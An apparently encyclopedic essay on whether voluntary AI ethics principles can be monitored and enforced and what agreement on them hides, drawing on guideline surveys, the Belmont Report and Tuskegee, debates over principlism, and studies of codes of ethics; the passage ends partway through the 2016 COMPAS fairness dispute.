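# Voluntary AI ethics principles: whether they can be monitored and enforced, and what agreement on them hides

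## AI ethics principles and the two doubts about them

AI ethics principles are general statements of value about how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Companies, governments, universities, professional bodies and campaign groups publish them. Typical examples are that AI should be fair, respect privacy or benefit humanity. The principles are usually voluntary, meaning no law requires an organisation to adopt or follow them. Most date from 2017 or later, and AI companies continue to sign new statements, including the White House accord of September 2026 and the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026.

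Critics raise two doubts about such statements. One is that nobody outside a company can check whether it keeps its promises or make it do so. The other is that people who endorse the same words mean different things by them, so their agreement hides a dispute about values. The doubts are independent, since a clear promise can be impossible to enforce, and signatories can disagree about what a legally enforceable text means.

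### Principles, commitments and laws

A principle does not by itself settle what to do in a given case. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) cites a principle from New Zealand under which fairness requires that AI systems "do not unjustly harm". A developer who accepts this still has to work out which harms are unjust.

A commitment is a promise to do, or not to do, a specific thing. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of industry pledges not to develop technology for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Outsiders can hold a company to such a pledge because they know roughly what would count as breaking it.

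A law applies whether or not a company has agreed to it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain uses of AI and sets fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaking those bans. Such laws are still rare compared with non-binding texts. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) compared 13 documents on AI that bodies such as the EU, the OECD and UNESCO issued between January 2018 and August 2025, and the AI Act was the only regulation among them.

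Everyday usage blurs these terms. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, an online catalogue of such texts, labels Deutsche Telekom's 2018 guidelines a "voluntary commitment" and a paper from Norway's data protection authority a "recommendation". The first label means that a company addressed the text to itself, whether or not the text names any action that somebody could check.

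### What the surveys counted

The best-known count of AI ethics guidelines appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019). The three researchers, at ETH Zurich, wanted to know whether the world was converging on a shared idea of ethical AI. They searched four web pages that collected links to guidelines, ran six Google searches, followed up references, and added new texts until 23 April 2019. They found 84 documents, including 19 from companies and 18 from government agencies. No African or South American country had produced its own. They then tagged the texts by hand. Of the 3,457 tags, 1,180 concerned ethical principles, and they sorted these into eleven groups.

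| Principle | Documents (of 84) | What the documents put under the word |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Disclosure of source code, of data use, of a system's limits, or of investments in AI |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Absence of bias; a right to appeal; fair access to AI and its benefits |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Bodily injury, discrimination, loss of privacy; occasionally loss of skills |
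| Responsibility | 60 | Developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry as the answerable party |
| Privacy | 47 | A value or a right; technical safeguards or new laws |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | Customers, humanity, all sentient creatures or the planet as beneficiaries |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Freedom to flourish, or freedom from manipulation and surveillance |
| Trust | 28 | Calls to build trust in AI; one warning against too much of it |
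| Sustainability | 14 | Energy use and ecosystems; also job losses and peace |
| Dignity | 13 | No definition, but links to human rights |
| Solidarity | 6 | Social safety nets; sharing of AI's gains |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half. Jobin and colleagues called this an emerging convergence, though most of their paper qualifies this claim. The documents differed in how they interpreted each principle, why they valued it, whom it applied to and how to implement it. Some differences followed the interests of the writers. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly proposed audits to achieve transparency, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. The documents also disagreed about responsibility, including whether an AI system could itself be accountable or only the humans around it.

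The convergence also results partly from how the principles were counted. The group "justice and fairness" included bias, diversity, accessibility, consistency and legal redress, so a document on diversity and a document on redress each added one to the total of 68. Other reviewers grouped the principles differently and got different lists. In the reviews tabulated by *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), one team found five shared principles in 6 documents, another found ten in 27, and a third found eight in 36. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, by Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, compares four such reviews with its own. Justice and fairness was the only principle on the core lists of all four.

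Later surveys covered more documents and found much the same. Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a report for the Council of Europe, reviewed 116 documents and again found no principle common to all. Most of the texts favoured transparency, but it was unclear whether that meant publishing source code, publishing the underlying databases, or something else. Corrêa and colleagues collected 200 documents from 37 countries and sorted their contents into 17 principles. They classed 98% of the documents as guidelines without legal force, and only 2% offered practical tools for applying the principles.

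Their collection also shows that documents can mean very different things by the same word. The New Zealand text ties fairness to avoiding unjust harm, while a policy paper from the Internet Society ties it to economic opportunity for all, and a system could easily achieve one without the other. Corrêa and colleagues repeat a sharper example, from an earlier review, of two texts that both count as endorsing privacy but differ on consent. A Chinese white paper of 2018 accepted that AI might gather more information about people than they had agreed to give, while an Indian government paper called for enough public awareness for people to consent properly.

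The principles in a guideline also vary with who wrote it. Rudschies and colleagues compared 40 guidelines by type of author. Freedom appeared in 71% of those from public bodies, 64% of those from experts and none of the 12 from companies. Explainability, the idea that people should be able to learn why a system decided as it did, appeared in 93% of the guidelines from public bodies and half of those from companies. A reviewer who keeps only the principles that most documents share will therefore tend to drop the ones that companies leave out.

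The largest recent count, *Ethics by Configuration* (2026), examined 40,079 files that programmers write to instruct and configure AI coding agents. It found that 39.4% contained at least one statement related to ethics, mostly on four principles. The vocabulary has evidently spread well beyond corporate declarations, but a count cannot show whether the statements change anything.

### The first doubt: checking and compelling

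The complaint that nobody can hold companies to their AI ethics principles covers several problems that need different remedies. Suppose a company promises to give outside testers two months with every new model before release. Monitoring means gathering information about what the company does, for instance by noting release dates and talking to staff. Verification means establishing whether the company kept its promise, using evidence it does not control, such as the testers' own dated records. Enforcement means penalizing the company if it broke the promise. Courts can do this, but so can a customer who cancels a contract, engineers who resign, or a public that turns against the company.

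Disclosure, verification and enforcement can each fail while the others work. A company may publish a great deal about itself that nobody can check. Testers may prove a breach and find that nobody cares. Thilo Hagendorff, who reviewed about twenty sets of guidelines, was complaining mainly about enforcement when he wrote that AI ethics "lacks mechanisms to reinforce its own normative claims". *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace* quotes this line in its discussion of what optional guidelines achieve.

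The economics of crime offers a simple way to see what enforcement would take. Let *C* be the cost of keeping a promise, *p* the chance that others detect a breach, and *L* the loss the company suffers if they do. A company that cares only about its own interest keeps the promise when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Monitoring and verification raise *p*. Enforcement raises *L*.

In a hypothetical case, keeping a promise would delay a product and cost a company $50 million, while being caught breaking it would cost $10 million. If the chance of detection is 0.5, breaking the promise costs $5 million on average, so the company breaks it. Better monitoring or transparency alone would not change this, because even certain detection would cost the company only $10 million. Someone would have to increase the loss from being caught, to more than $100 million if the chance of detection stayed at 0.5.

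The condition leaves out several factors. Companies deal with the same governments, customers and recruits year after year, so a breach can cost them more than once. If the invented $10 million were an annual loss that lasted ten years, it would total $100 million before interest, and the two sides of the condition would be equal. The cost of keeping a promise can also fall, for example when rivals accept the same delay. Some people in companies also sincerely support the principles. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, takes some hope from staff protests at Google, though he adds that employees who put the public first often suffer serious personal consequences. He also thinks reputation restrains a company only while the public remembers.

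So the condition is a poor way to predict what any real company will do. It is more useful for asking people who expect a voluntary promise to hold which of the three quantities they think is favourable, and why. It also assumes that everyone can tell whether a promise has been broken. They can if the promise is to test for two months, but if the promise is to be fair, they must first decide what fairness requires, which leads to the second doubt.

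### The second doubt: agreement on words

The argument has four steps. A principle uses a concept whose meaning people dispute. Applying the principle requires specification, which means turning it into a rule definite enough to follow. Each specification involves a choice between values. So people who agree on the principle have not yet agreed on the rule, and the reasons for the principle do not automatically justify the rule.

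The first step rests on the idea of an "essentially contested concept", a term the British philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced in 1956. One of his examples was democracy. Calling a country democratic is normally praise, but democracy has several parts, such as elections, equality among citizens and popular participation, and people can rank them differently for good reasons. Neither more facts nor a clearer definition would settle the argument. Mittelstadt puts fairness and dignity in this class because people rationally and sincerely hold conflicting interpretations of them. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) treats privacy in the same way and adds that what someone means by fairness depends partly on their professional community, so even colleagues on one project can use the same word and misunderstand each other.

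For example, a bank that uses AI to decide on loans might accept that AI should be transparent. It then has to translate this principle into a general norm, perhaps that applicants should understand decisions about them, and then into a concrete requirement. It could tell each rejected applicant which factors counted most against them, which would help those who want to appeal. Or it could let an outside auditor examine the whole model, which would be better for catching patterns across thousands of loans that no single applicant could see. A bank with a limited budget has to favour one, and the principle of transparency doesn't settle which. Mittelstadt concludes that every stage of such a translation needs its own justification.

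That conclusion does not imply that people will disagree about every rule, or that a principle permits anything. A bank that refused loans in secret, with no reasons and no audit, would fail on either reading of transparency. The surveys show that documents with the same headings contain different recommendations. Some of that difference may be a matter of emphasis, since a data protection office naturally writes about data, and the drafters might readily agree if shown a specific rule.

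Whittlestone and colleagues add that principles can conflict with one another as well as be read in several ways. They use "tension" for any conflict between important values or goals where it seems necessary to give up one to realise the other. For example, a UK House of Lords committee declared it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. Yet some systems that could not do this could already diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors, and patients might reasonably prefer the better diagnosis. The committee's rule looks like a plain application of one principle, but it puts explanation ahead of accuracy in such cases without mentioning the trade-off.

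Some tensions are strict trade-offs, while others come from the present state of technology and may disappear. When Google DeepMind worked with the Royal Free Hospital in London on the early diagnosis of kidney injury, the aim of better diagnosis conflicted with the privacy of patients' data. A method that needed less personal data would ease that conflict without anyone changing their values. This gives Whittlestone and colleagues a practical reason to want tensions in the open, since people can look for a way round a conflict once they admit it exists. A report that the same Cambridge centre wrote with the Nuffield Foundation names four central tensions, including the one between using data to improve services and respecting individuals' privacy, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of ‘principles’*.

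Drafting principles also involves a trade-off between wide agreement and practical guidance. Whittlestone and colleagues observe that almost everyone can accept "the benefit of humanity" because the phrase commits them to so little. The pledge against autonomous weapons is specific enough to guide action, but many people disagree with it. Whittlestone and colleagues also wonder whether the overlap between lists of principles reflects a deep consensus or whether the drafters had simply read the same papers.

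### Vagueness, disagreement and deliberate ambiguity

A statement of principles may contain a vague word for different reasons, and only some of them are a concern. Vagueness is harmless when it leaves open a detail that the parties do not much care about. For example, if a company promises applicants a "prompt" explanation, one signatory may take that to mean a week and another two weeks, but both will accept ten days when somebody proposes it.

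Disagreement goes deeper when each party sincerely thinks its own reading of fairness is correct, defends it with reasons, and sticks to it even when doing so is to its disadvantage. Such parties can still work together usefully through what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people settle a matter at one level of generality while they disagree at another. The danger is that they forget they have settled only part of it.

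A signatory uses deliberate ambiguity when it picks a word because the public will take it to mean one thing while the company goes on doing another. The word "fair" looks the same whoever wrote it, so the company's behaviour is a better guide than its wording. A company that resists every attempt to define its terms, or changes its definition whenever a product launch requires it, invites suspicion. Vagueness needs a little more drafting, and honest disagreement needs a fair procedure for deciding between readings. Neither remedy helps much against deliberate ambiguity unless someone other than the company has the final say on what the text means.

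### Ethics washing and the reply to it

The charge of ethics washing is that a company publishes principles to gain trust or avert regulation, without changing its conduct. Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, made this charge in 2018, arguing that industry was offering ethics as a way to escape regulation. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, made the same charge. He complained that the group, which included many industry representatives, had weakened the "red lines" around uses of AI that he wanted to forbid outright.

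Mittelstadt notes that company declarations give policy-makers a reason not to pursue new regulation. Ienca and Vayena warn that, because private companies have a conflict of interest, their self-regulation is at particular risk of becoming a way to avoid binding rules. Stephen Cave, who directed the Cambridge centre and co-wrote the paper on tensions, told the Nuffield Foundation that principles were to a significant degree postponing the ethical debate, and could distract from "measures with real bite, like regulation".

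Ethics washing is hard to prove. Rudschies and colleagues found that companies favour principles for which legislation already exists, such as privacy and non-discrimination. Ethics washing would explain this, since a promise to obey the law commits a company to nothing new, but so would cautious company lawyers who don't intend to deceive anyone. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles that OpenAI had published on its website up to July 2025. Only 16 used any form of the word "ethics", while "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. The researchers interpret this as a narrowing of the company's public language and connect it with ethics washing. But word counts measure a company's vocabulary, not how much serious work it does under the heading of safety or ethics.

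Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, replied to the wider suspicion in 2020. She accepted that companies abuse the language of ethics, but thought that some critics had made the opposite error, which she called ethics bashing, by treating all moral reasoning in and around companies as a sham. That dismisses the work of people who ask, before a product exists, whom it might hurt. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) also defends principles, against the critic Luke Munn, who had called them meaningless and without consequences for those who ignore them. It judges such criticism unfair, because much work with principles belongs to a wider effort to bring AI systems and ethics closer together. This answers the charge of meaninglessness better than the charge that ignoring principles has no consequences, because people can abandon even a sincere effort without penalty.

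Bietti's point holds because the charge of ethics washing combines a claim about motive with a claim about failure to act, and critics often prove only the motive. A company may publish principles purely to please regulators, yet its engineers may later use them to challenge management. Another may publish them in good faith and change nothing. Outsiders have some hope of checking a company's conduct, but little hope of checking its motive. Mittelstadt compares AI with medicine, where principles came to shape conduct with the backing of review committees and licensing boards.

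## Medical research ethics: the Belmont Report and the institutions behind it

The review committees of American medical research got their legal basis because of a scandal, four years before the Belmont Report gave the best-known statement of the principles behind them. In AI, the principles came first, and most of the institutions still don't exist.

### From Tuskegee to the Belmont Report

In 1932 the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama began a study of the effects of untreated syphilis. They enrolled 600 Black men, 399 of whom had the disease. The researchers did not obtain informed consent, and they told the men they were treating them for "bad blood", a local name for several ailments. By 1943 penicillin was the preferred treatment for syphilis, according to *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention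 (CDC), but nobody offered it to the men. The researchers did not infect anyone, though many people believe they did, an error that CDC's *About The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee* corrects.

The study went on until 1972, when the Associated Press published a story about it. An official panel called the study "ethically unjustified", and the government ended it that November. A lawsuit on behalf of the men and their families led to a $10 million settlement in 1974.

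Medicine had plenty of ethical principles during those forty years, but the Public Health Service continued its study anyway. The American Medical Association had published a code in 1847. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the trials of doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and the Helsinki Declaration on medical research followed in 1964.

Congress responded in July 1974 with the National Research Act (*Public Law 93-348*), which required an eleven-member National Commission to identify the ethical principles that should govern research on human subjects. Exactly five members had to have done such research. The commissioners met monthly for nearly four years. *The Belmont Report* (1978) is named after the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont conference centre, where they spent four days in February 1976. The report, which the US Department of Health and Human Services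 (HHS) keeps online, sets out three principles and ties each to a practice.

| Principle | What it asks of researchers | Practice | A question the commissioners left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Let people decide for themselves; protect those who cannot | Informed consent | Should prisoners be free to volunteer, or does prison make a free choice impossible? |
| Beneficence | Do no harm; maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms | Weighing risks against benefits | May researchers expose children to more than minimal risk if only future children will gain? |
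| Justice | Share the burdens and benefits of research fairly | Choosing subjects | Does fairness mean equal shares, or shares by need, effort, contribution or merit? |

The last column shows that these principles are no more precise than the ones in AI guidelines. The commissioners admitted that the principles "cannot always be applied so as to resolve beyond dispute particular ethical problems". But they went some way towards rules. On consent, for example, they asked how much a researcher must tell a volunteer. They rejected the standard of whatever practitioners usually tell people, because research happens where no usual practice exists. They thought the standard from malpractice law, whatever a reasonable patient would want to know, also required too little, since a volunteer who takes on risk without needing treatment may want to know more than a patient does. So they suggested a standard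 of the "reasonable volunteer", who knows that the procedure is not necessary for their care and that doctors may not fully understand it. A review board can use that standard to judge a consent form.

### How the principles got their force

Federal regulations on human subjects and review boards were already in place when the Belmont Report appeared. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1978) dates its basic regulations to 30 May 1974, six weeks before the Act created the Commission. The Act also made review boards a condition of federal health research grants.

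Under the United States Code's *Institutional review boards; ethics guidance program* (2021) and the sections that follow it, an institution that wants federal health money for research on people must show that it has a review board. The government may not fund the project unless a majority of the board's reviewing members recommend it. In the condition *p* × *L* > *C*, the loss *L* is the whole grant, and the chance *p* of being caught without approval is close to 1 because the funder asks for the approval before it pays. According to CDC's *Effects on Research*, sixteen federal departments and agencies adopted a common policy on human subjects in 1991.

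The arrangement has weak points. The institution that wants the grant also sets up the board. The board approves the consent form but doesn't see the researcher explain it to a patient, so *p* falls sharply once the work begins. The funding condition also doesn't apply to research for which nobody seeks government funding. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked on the Commission's staff, recalled in a 2004 interview for HHS that there was some reason to think Congress would have liked to control individual physicians too, but that it settled on publicly funded research because controlling physicians was politically unacceptable.

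Licensing and malpractice law cover much of what research funding does not. A doctor who loses a licence cannot practise, and a patient harmed by a doctor's negligence can sue. Licensing boards and courts enforce narrower duties, such as the duty to tell patients about risks, rather than "beneficence" itself. Courts and professional bodies have worked out through many disputes what those duties require.

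### Four principles, and whether they are only a checklist

The version of these principles that most medical students learn comes from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), by the American philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Beauchamp had also worked on the Belmont Report. The book covers medical treatment as well as research and has four principles: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. Respect for autonomy means supporting people's ability to make their own informed choices. The book separates the duty to avoid harm (non-maleficence) from the duty to do good (beneficence), which the Commission had put under one heading. Justice concerns the fair distribution of benefits, risks and costs. Each principle binds a doctor unless it conflicts with another. None automatically takes priority, so the doctor has to specify what each requires in the particular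 case and then balance them.

K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert attacked this approach in 1990 and named it "principlism". They argued that the principles work only as a checklist of things worth remembering. A real moral theory, they said, would explain how its parts fit together and what to do when they clash, whereas each of the four principles combines considerations from rival theories without reconciling them. On their account, the principle of justice gives a doctor no guidance beyond the need to think about distribution.

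*The Value of Consensus* (Benjamin, 1995) recounts a case from the bioethicist Ruth Macklin that fits their description rather well. A hospital ethics committee tried to write a policy for pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse life-saving blood transfusions. Some members thought these women had the same right to refuse as any other adult. Some physicians regarded the fetus as a second patient and could not in good conscience accept the refusal. After two years the committee gave up on writing a policy, described the competing principles, and left the decision to patient and clinician.

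Beauchamp replied that he and Childress had never claimed that principles settle cases on their own. He argued that their method included specifying and balancing the principles, and that the rules Clouser and Gert preferred, such as the rule against deceiving people, also need interpretation. Raanan Gillon, a British doctor and philosopher, accepted that the four principles come with no ranking. He valued them as a common moral language that let people of different faiths and philosophies at least see what they were arguing about.

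Both replies seem right, but making them means accepting much of Clouser and Gert's objection. If the principles need specifying, a lot depends on who specifies them and who can overrule that person. In medicine, a review board or a judge may examine a doctor's reading of "autonomy". The objection is more serious in a field where the person applying the checklist also makes the final decision.

### What the commissioners agreed about

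Toulmin's experience on the Commission suggested to him that principles mattered less than people thought. In a lecture published as Toulmin (1982), *Equity and Principles*, he recalled that the eleven commissioners came close to agreement on almost everything, including quite detailed recommendations, though many onlookers had expected them to produce a mass of conflicting opinions. Five of the commissioners were scientists and the rest included lawyers and theologians, but they never split into scientists against the others.

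The commissioners reached agreement by working through the hard kinds of research one by one and comparing each closely with kinds where the answer was clearer. They disagreed only when they asked themselves which principles justified their conclusions. The Catholics cited Catholic principles and the humanists cited humanist ones. They agreed on what to recommend, but "they could not agree why they agreed about it". Toulmin thought they were surer of their shared judgments, for example about consent procedures for research on five-year-olds, than of any principle that supposedly supported them.

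*The Abuse of Casuistry*, which Toulmin wrote with Albert Jonsen, one of the eleven, gives the same account, so the testimony does not rest on one observer. However, both men were arguing for case-by-case reasoning, and their account suits that argument. It also omits the important fact that the same eleven people put their names to three principles. They disagreed about the religious or philosophical foundations of those principles and apparently never settled how to weigh one principle against another. Toulmin said in 2004 that they had been "too easily satisfied" with the formulation and had not thought enough about how to balance the principles.

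He also explained that the comparisons worked because everyone on the Commission regarded Tuskegee as wicked, which gave them a fixed point for judging harder cases. A group with no such shared example would find the method much more difficult.

### Two kinds of incomplete agreement

Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, gives a general account of what Toulmin saw. An incompletely theorized agreement lacks part of the reasoning that links a general theory to a concrete conclusion, and the gap can be at either end.

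People sometimes agree on particulars but not on theory. They may all want to protect endangered species, some out of a duty to nature, some for the stability of ecosystems, and some because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. They can write and apply a law without settling which reason is right. Sunstein thinks courts depend on such agreements, because judges with different philosophies have to decide many cases quickly and keep working together. Toulmin's commissioners, who agreed on recommendations for different reasons, are a nearly perfect example.

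At other times people agree on an abstraction and dispute the particulars. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion, and many who believe in racial equality are divided over affirmative action. Sunstein calls such agreements incompletely specified. In an intermediate case, people share a mid-level principle, such as a ban on racial discrimination by government, but disagree about both the theory behind it and what it forbids. Belmont's three principles roughly fit this intermediate case.

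Most AI principles are agreements on abstractions, as the surveys showed for privacy and fairness. A commitment like the pledge against autonomous weapons is closer to an agreement on particulars, because companies can sign it for different reasons.

Agreement on an abstraction can be useful. Sunstein points out that it has made constitutions possible, and that legislators have often created regulatory agencies by agreeing only that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable". This works because a court or agency outside the original agreement has the authority to decide what those words require. But when a company signs a statement that AI should be fair, the company itself usually decides what that means.

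Benjamin describes what can go wrong when a group values agreement for its own sake. A later presidential commission on medical ethics was divided over whether people have a right to health care. It reached near-unanimity partly by substituting a weaker "societal obligation" to provide access. Critics complained that the new wording took a political weapon away from people without care and avoided the real argument about distributive justice.

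But people who disagree about values can still write a precise rule. Members of Britain's Warnock Committee, which reported in the 1980s, held opposed views on the moral status of the human embryo. A majority nevertheless recommended allowing research on embryos only up to 14 days after fertilisation. The members still disagreed about moral status, but a laboratory could tell which day it had to stop. So disagreement about values doesn't by itself explain why AI principles are vague. Their drafters could have bargained over specific conduct, as Warnock's members did, though they would probably have collected fewer signatures.

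### Mittelstadt's four differences

Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that medicine's success with principles was a poor guide to AI, because AI development lacked four things that medicine has. AI development has since partly gained some of them.

Medicine has a common aim, the health of the patient, and doctors have fiduciary duties, which are legal or professional obligations to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. The developers, buyers and subjects of a system that scores insurance customers want different things, and company staff answer to shareholders. Mittelstadt thought this made ethical decisions competitive rather than cooperative. However, Anthropic began as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against profit, and OpenAI's business took the same form in October 2025. Under Delaware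 law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over a failure to do that balancing, so members of the public have much less recourse than a patient does.

Medicine also has a long professional history, in which it has developed detailed accounts of what a good doctor does and often revised them after disasters. AI developers come from many disciplines, work in large teams, and may never see the people their decisions affect. The codes of the main computing societies, the ACM and the IEEE, were short and theoretical compared with medicine's. Since 2019 the leading companies have developed some shared habits, such as releasing new models with a technical account of their tests and risks. These are norms of a sort, but they belong to companies, and AI development is still not a profession from which an engineer could be expelled for ignoring them.

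The lack of proven methods for turning principles into practice has changed more. Mittelstadt observed that hospital staff seldom reason from high-level principles; they follow institutional policies and precedents that already reflect them. AI had few such policies or precedents in 2019. It now has a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST and an international management standard, both published in 2023, as well as companies' safety frameworks and long documents of instructions for how models should behave. Mittelstadt's main complaint about earlier methods was that they were procedural, meaning that they brought values into the development process without showing how far the finished product reflected them. The same complaint applies to much of the new material, including the NIST framework.

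On legal and professional accountability, Mittelstadt noted that most countries don't require a licence to write software, so a professional society's worst penalty, expulsion, does not stop anyone working. That is still true, but the EU's AI Act now carries fines, California requires frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and the White House accord of 2026 brings in outside auditors on a voluntary basis. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida also let a mother's lawsuit over her son's death proceed against Character.AI, partly on the theory that its chatbot was a defective product. Such lawsuits could in time do for AI some of what malpractice law does for medicine, by forcing courts to decide what a careful developer would have done.

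The four differences do not matter equally. The Public Health Service doctors belonged to an old profession with a common aim and a written code, yet they left the men at Tuskegee untreated. The reforms that followed added regulations, review boards and the threat of losing money. Mittelstadt partly acknowledges this when he argues that commercial pressure is less dangerous in hospitals than in AI companies because hospitals are strictly regulated. On that reading, AI's most serious gap is accountability. The other three differences still matter because enforcement requires a standard. A court, for example, can't find a developer negligent until somebody can describe competent development.

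Mittelstadt proposed licensing developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, and giving more attention to the ethics of whole businesses instead of individual engineers. His argument is best read as a list of the supports that principles need, some of which medicine itself still lacked in 1973.

### What codes of ethics do to behaviour

Mittelstadt supported his argument with research on whether written codes change what people do. The study closest to AI is McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of it, and had a link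 to the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, most adapted from real dilemmas programmers had posted online, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to responses in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a car's emissions only during emissions tests. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write software that evaded the test, as were 21 of the 56 who had not. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the three researchers, told his university, NC State (2018), that the question now was what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

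The result is narrower than it sounds, because the comparison group had also been told that the company had strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore compared a detailed code with a one-line assurance, rather than with no mention of ethics. The groups were also so small that, on a question as evenly split as the Volkswagen one, a gap had to reach nearly 20 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects. Mittelstadt writes that the code has little effect on "day-to-day decision-making", but the participants answered a questionnaire about an imaginary employer. McNamara and colleagues also list six earlier studies in other fields that found fewer unethical choices where a code was present, and two that found no significant effect.

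One of their side results is more encouraging. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. The researchers did not control who knew about the scandal, so the students who follow the news may simply have been more careful people. Still, the result fits the Commission's experience with Tuskegee, a case that everyone condemned and that was more useful than a general statement.

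Mittelstadt's broader evidence is *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Jennifer Kish-Gephart and two colleagues. It drew on more than 30 years of research to compare three sources of unethical choices at work: the person, the moral issue and the organisation. Mittelstadt reports that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and that codes helped only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. The finding about enforcement is probably right but not firmly established. *Good apples in good barrels*, a later paper on the same question, notes that the finding rests on a limited number of studies, and Schell-Busey (2009), in a dissertation on codes and corporate crime, describes the earlier literature as mixed. Companies that enforce their codes may also differ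 in other ways, such as having managers who care about ethics.

### Useless principles, or slow ones

Luke Munn's 2022 article "The uselessness of AI ethics" argues that AI ethics principles are meaningless, toothless and isolated. He calls them isolated because the industry and the education system around them mostly ignore ethics. An engineer might never have studied ethics and might work for managers who never raise it. Munn would rather put the effort into what he calls AI justice, which starts from the harm that systems do to particular groups and from who holds power over them.

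Elizabeth Seger, then a researcher at Cambridge, defended principlism in AI in the same year. She largely accepted the critics' complaint that principles are hard to translate into rules and designs, but she thought their main value was their influence on the culture of the field. Principles that people repeat in lectures, job interviews and conference papers can gradually change what developers expect of one another.

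Seger's defence answers the charge of isolation better than the other two, because isolated principles would need to change the culture around them. But it is hard to test, since a culture can take decades to change and principles are only one influence on it. Research on codes gives her some support, because a code seems to work better where the organisation's culture has absorbed it. The same research is also a reason not to expect principles to produce that culture by themselves. Generations of medical students learned their profession's ethics before 1972, but the government changed how it funded research on human beings only after a newspaper story and an act of Congress.

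## Fairness in a criminal risk score: one principle, incompatible definitions

The Belmont commissioners left open whether justice means equal shares or shares by need, effort or merit, and review boards could take up the question one study at a time. A company that sells software for scoring people can't postpone it, because the scores will be wrong more often for some groups than for others, whether or not anybody has decided which pattern of mistakes is fair. The best-studied example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 its critics and defenders examined records from the same Florida county, agreed on most of the figures, and reached opposite conclusions about its fairness.

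### The 2016 dispute

Courts have used COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Its maker, Northpointe, now trades as Equivant. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the article that began the dispute, the scores come from 137 questions, none of which is about race. Defendants answer them or officials fill them in from criminal records. Northpointe calls scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The company named some of the factors in its formula, such as education and employment, but kept the calculations secret.

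*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica, a non-profit American newsroom, checked the scores against whether people reoffended. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and kept only the pretrial scores. They matched these with court and jail records by name and date of birth. A person counted as reoffending if the police arrested them for a new crime within two years. The reporters also grouped medium and high scores together as "higher risk". The results below cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

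| Measure | Definition | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Reoffenders as a share of the whole group | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk label | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Share of reoffenders with a low-risk label | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of people with a higher-risk label who reoffended | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

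ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled higher risk, while white reoffenders were more often labeled low risk than Black reoffenders. Northpointe cited the last row, which shows that defendants labeled higher risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* still maintains that the scales are "equally accurate for blacks and whites".

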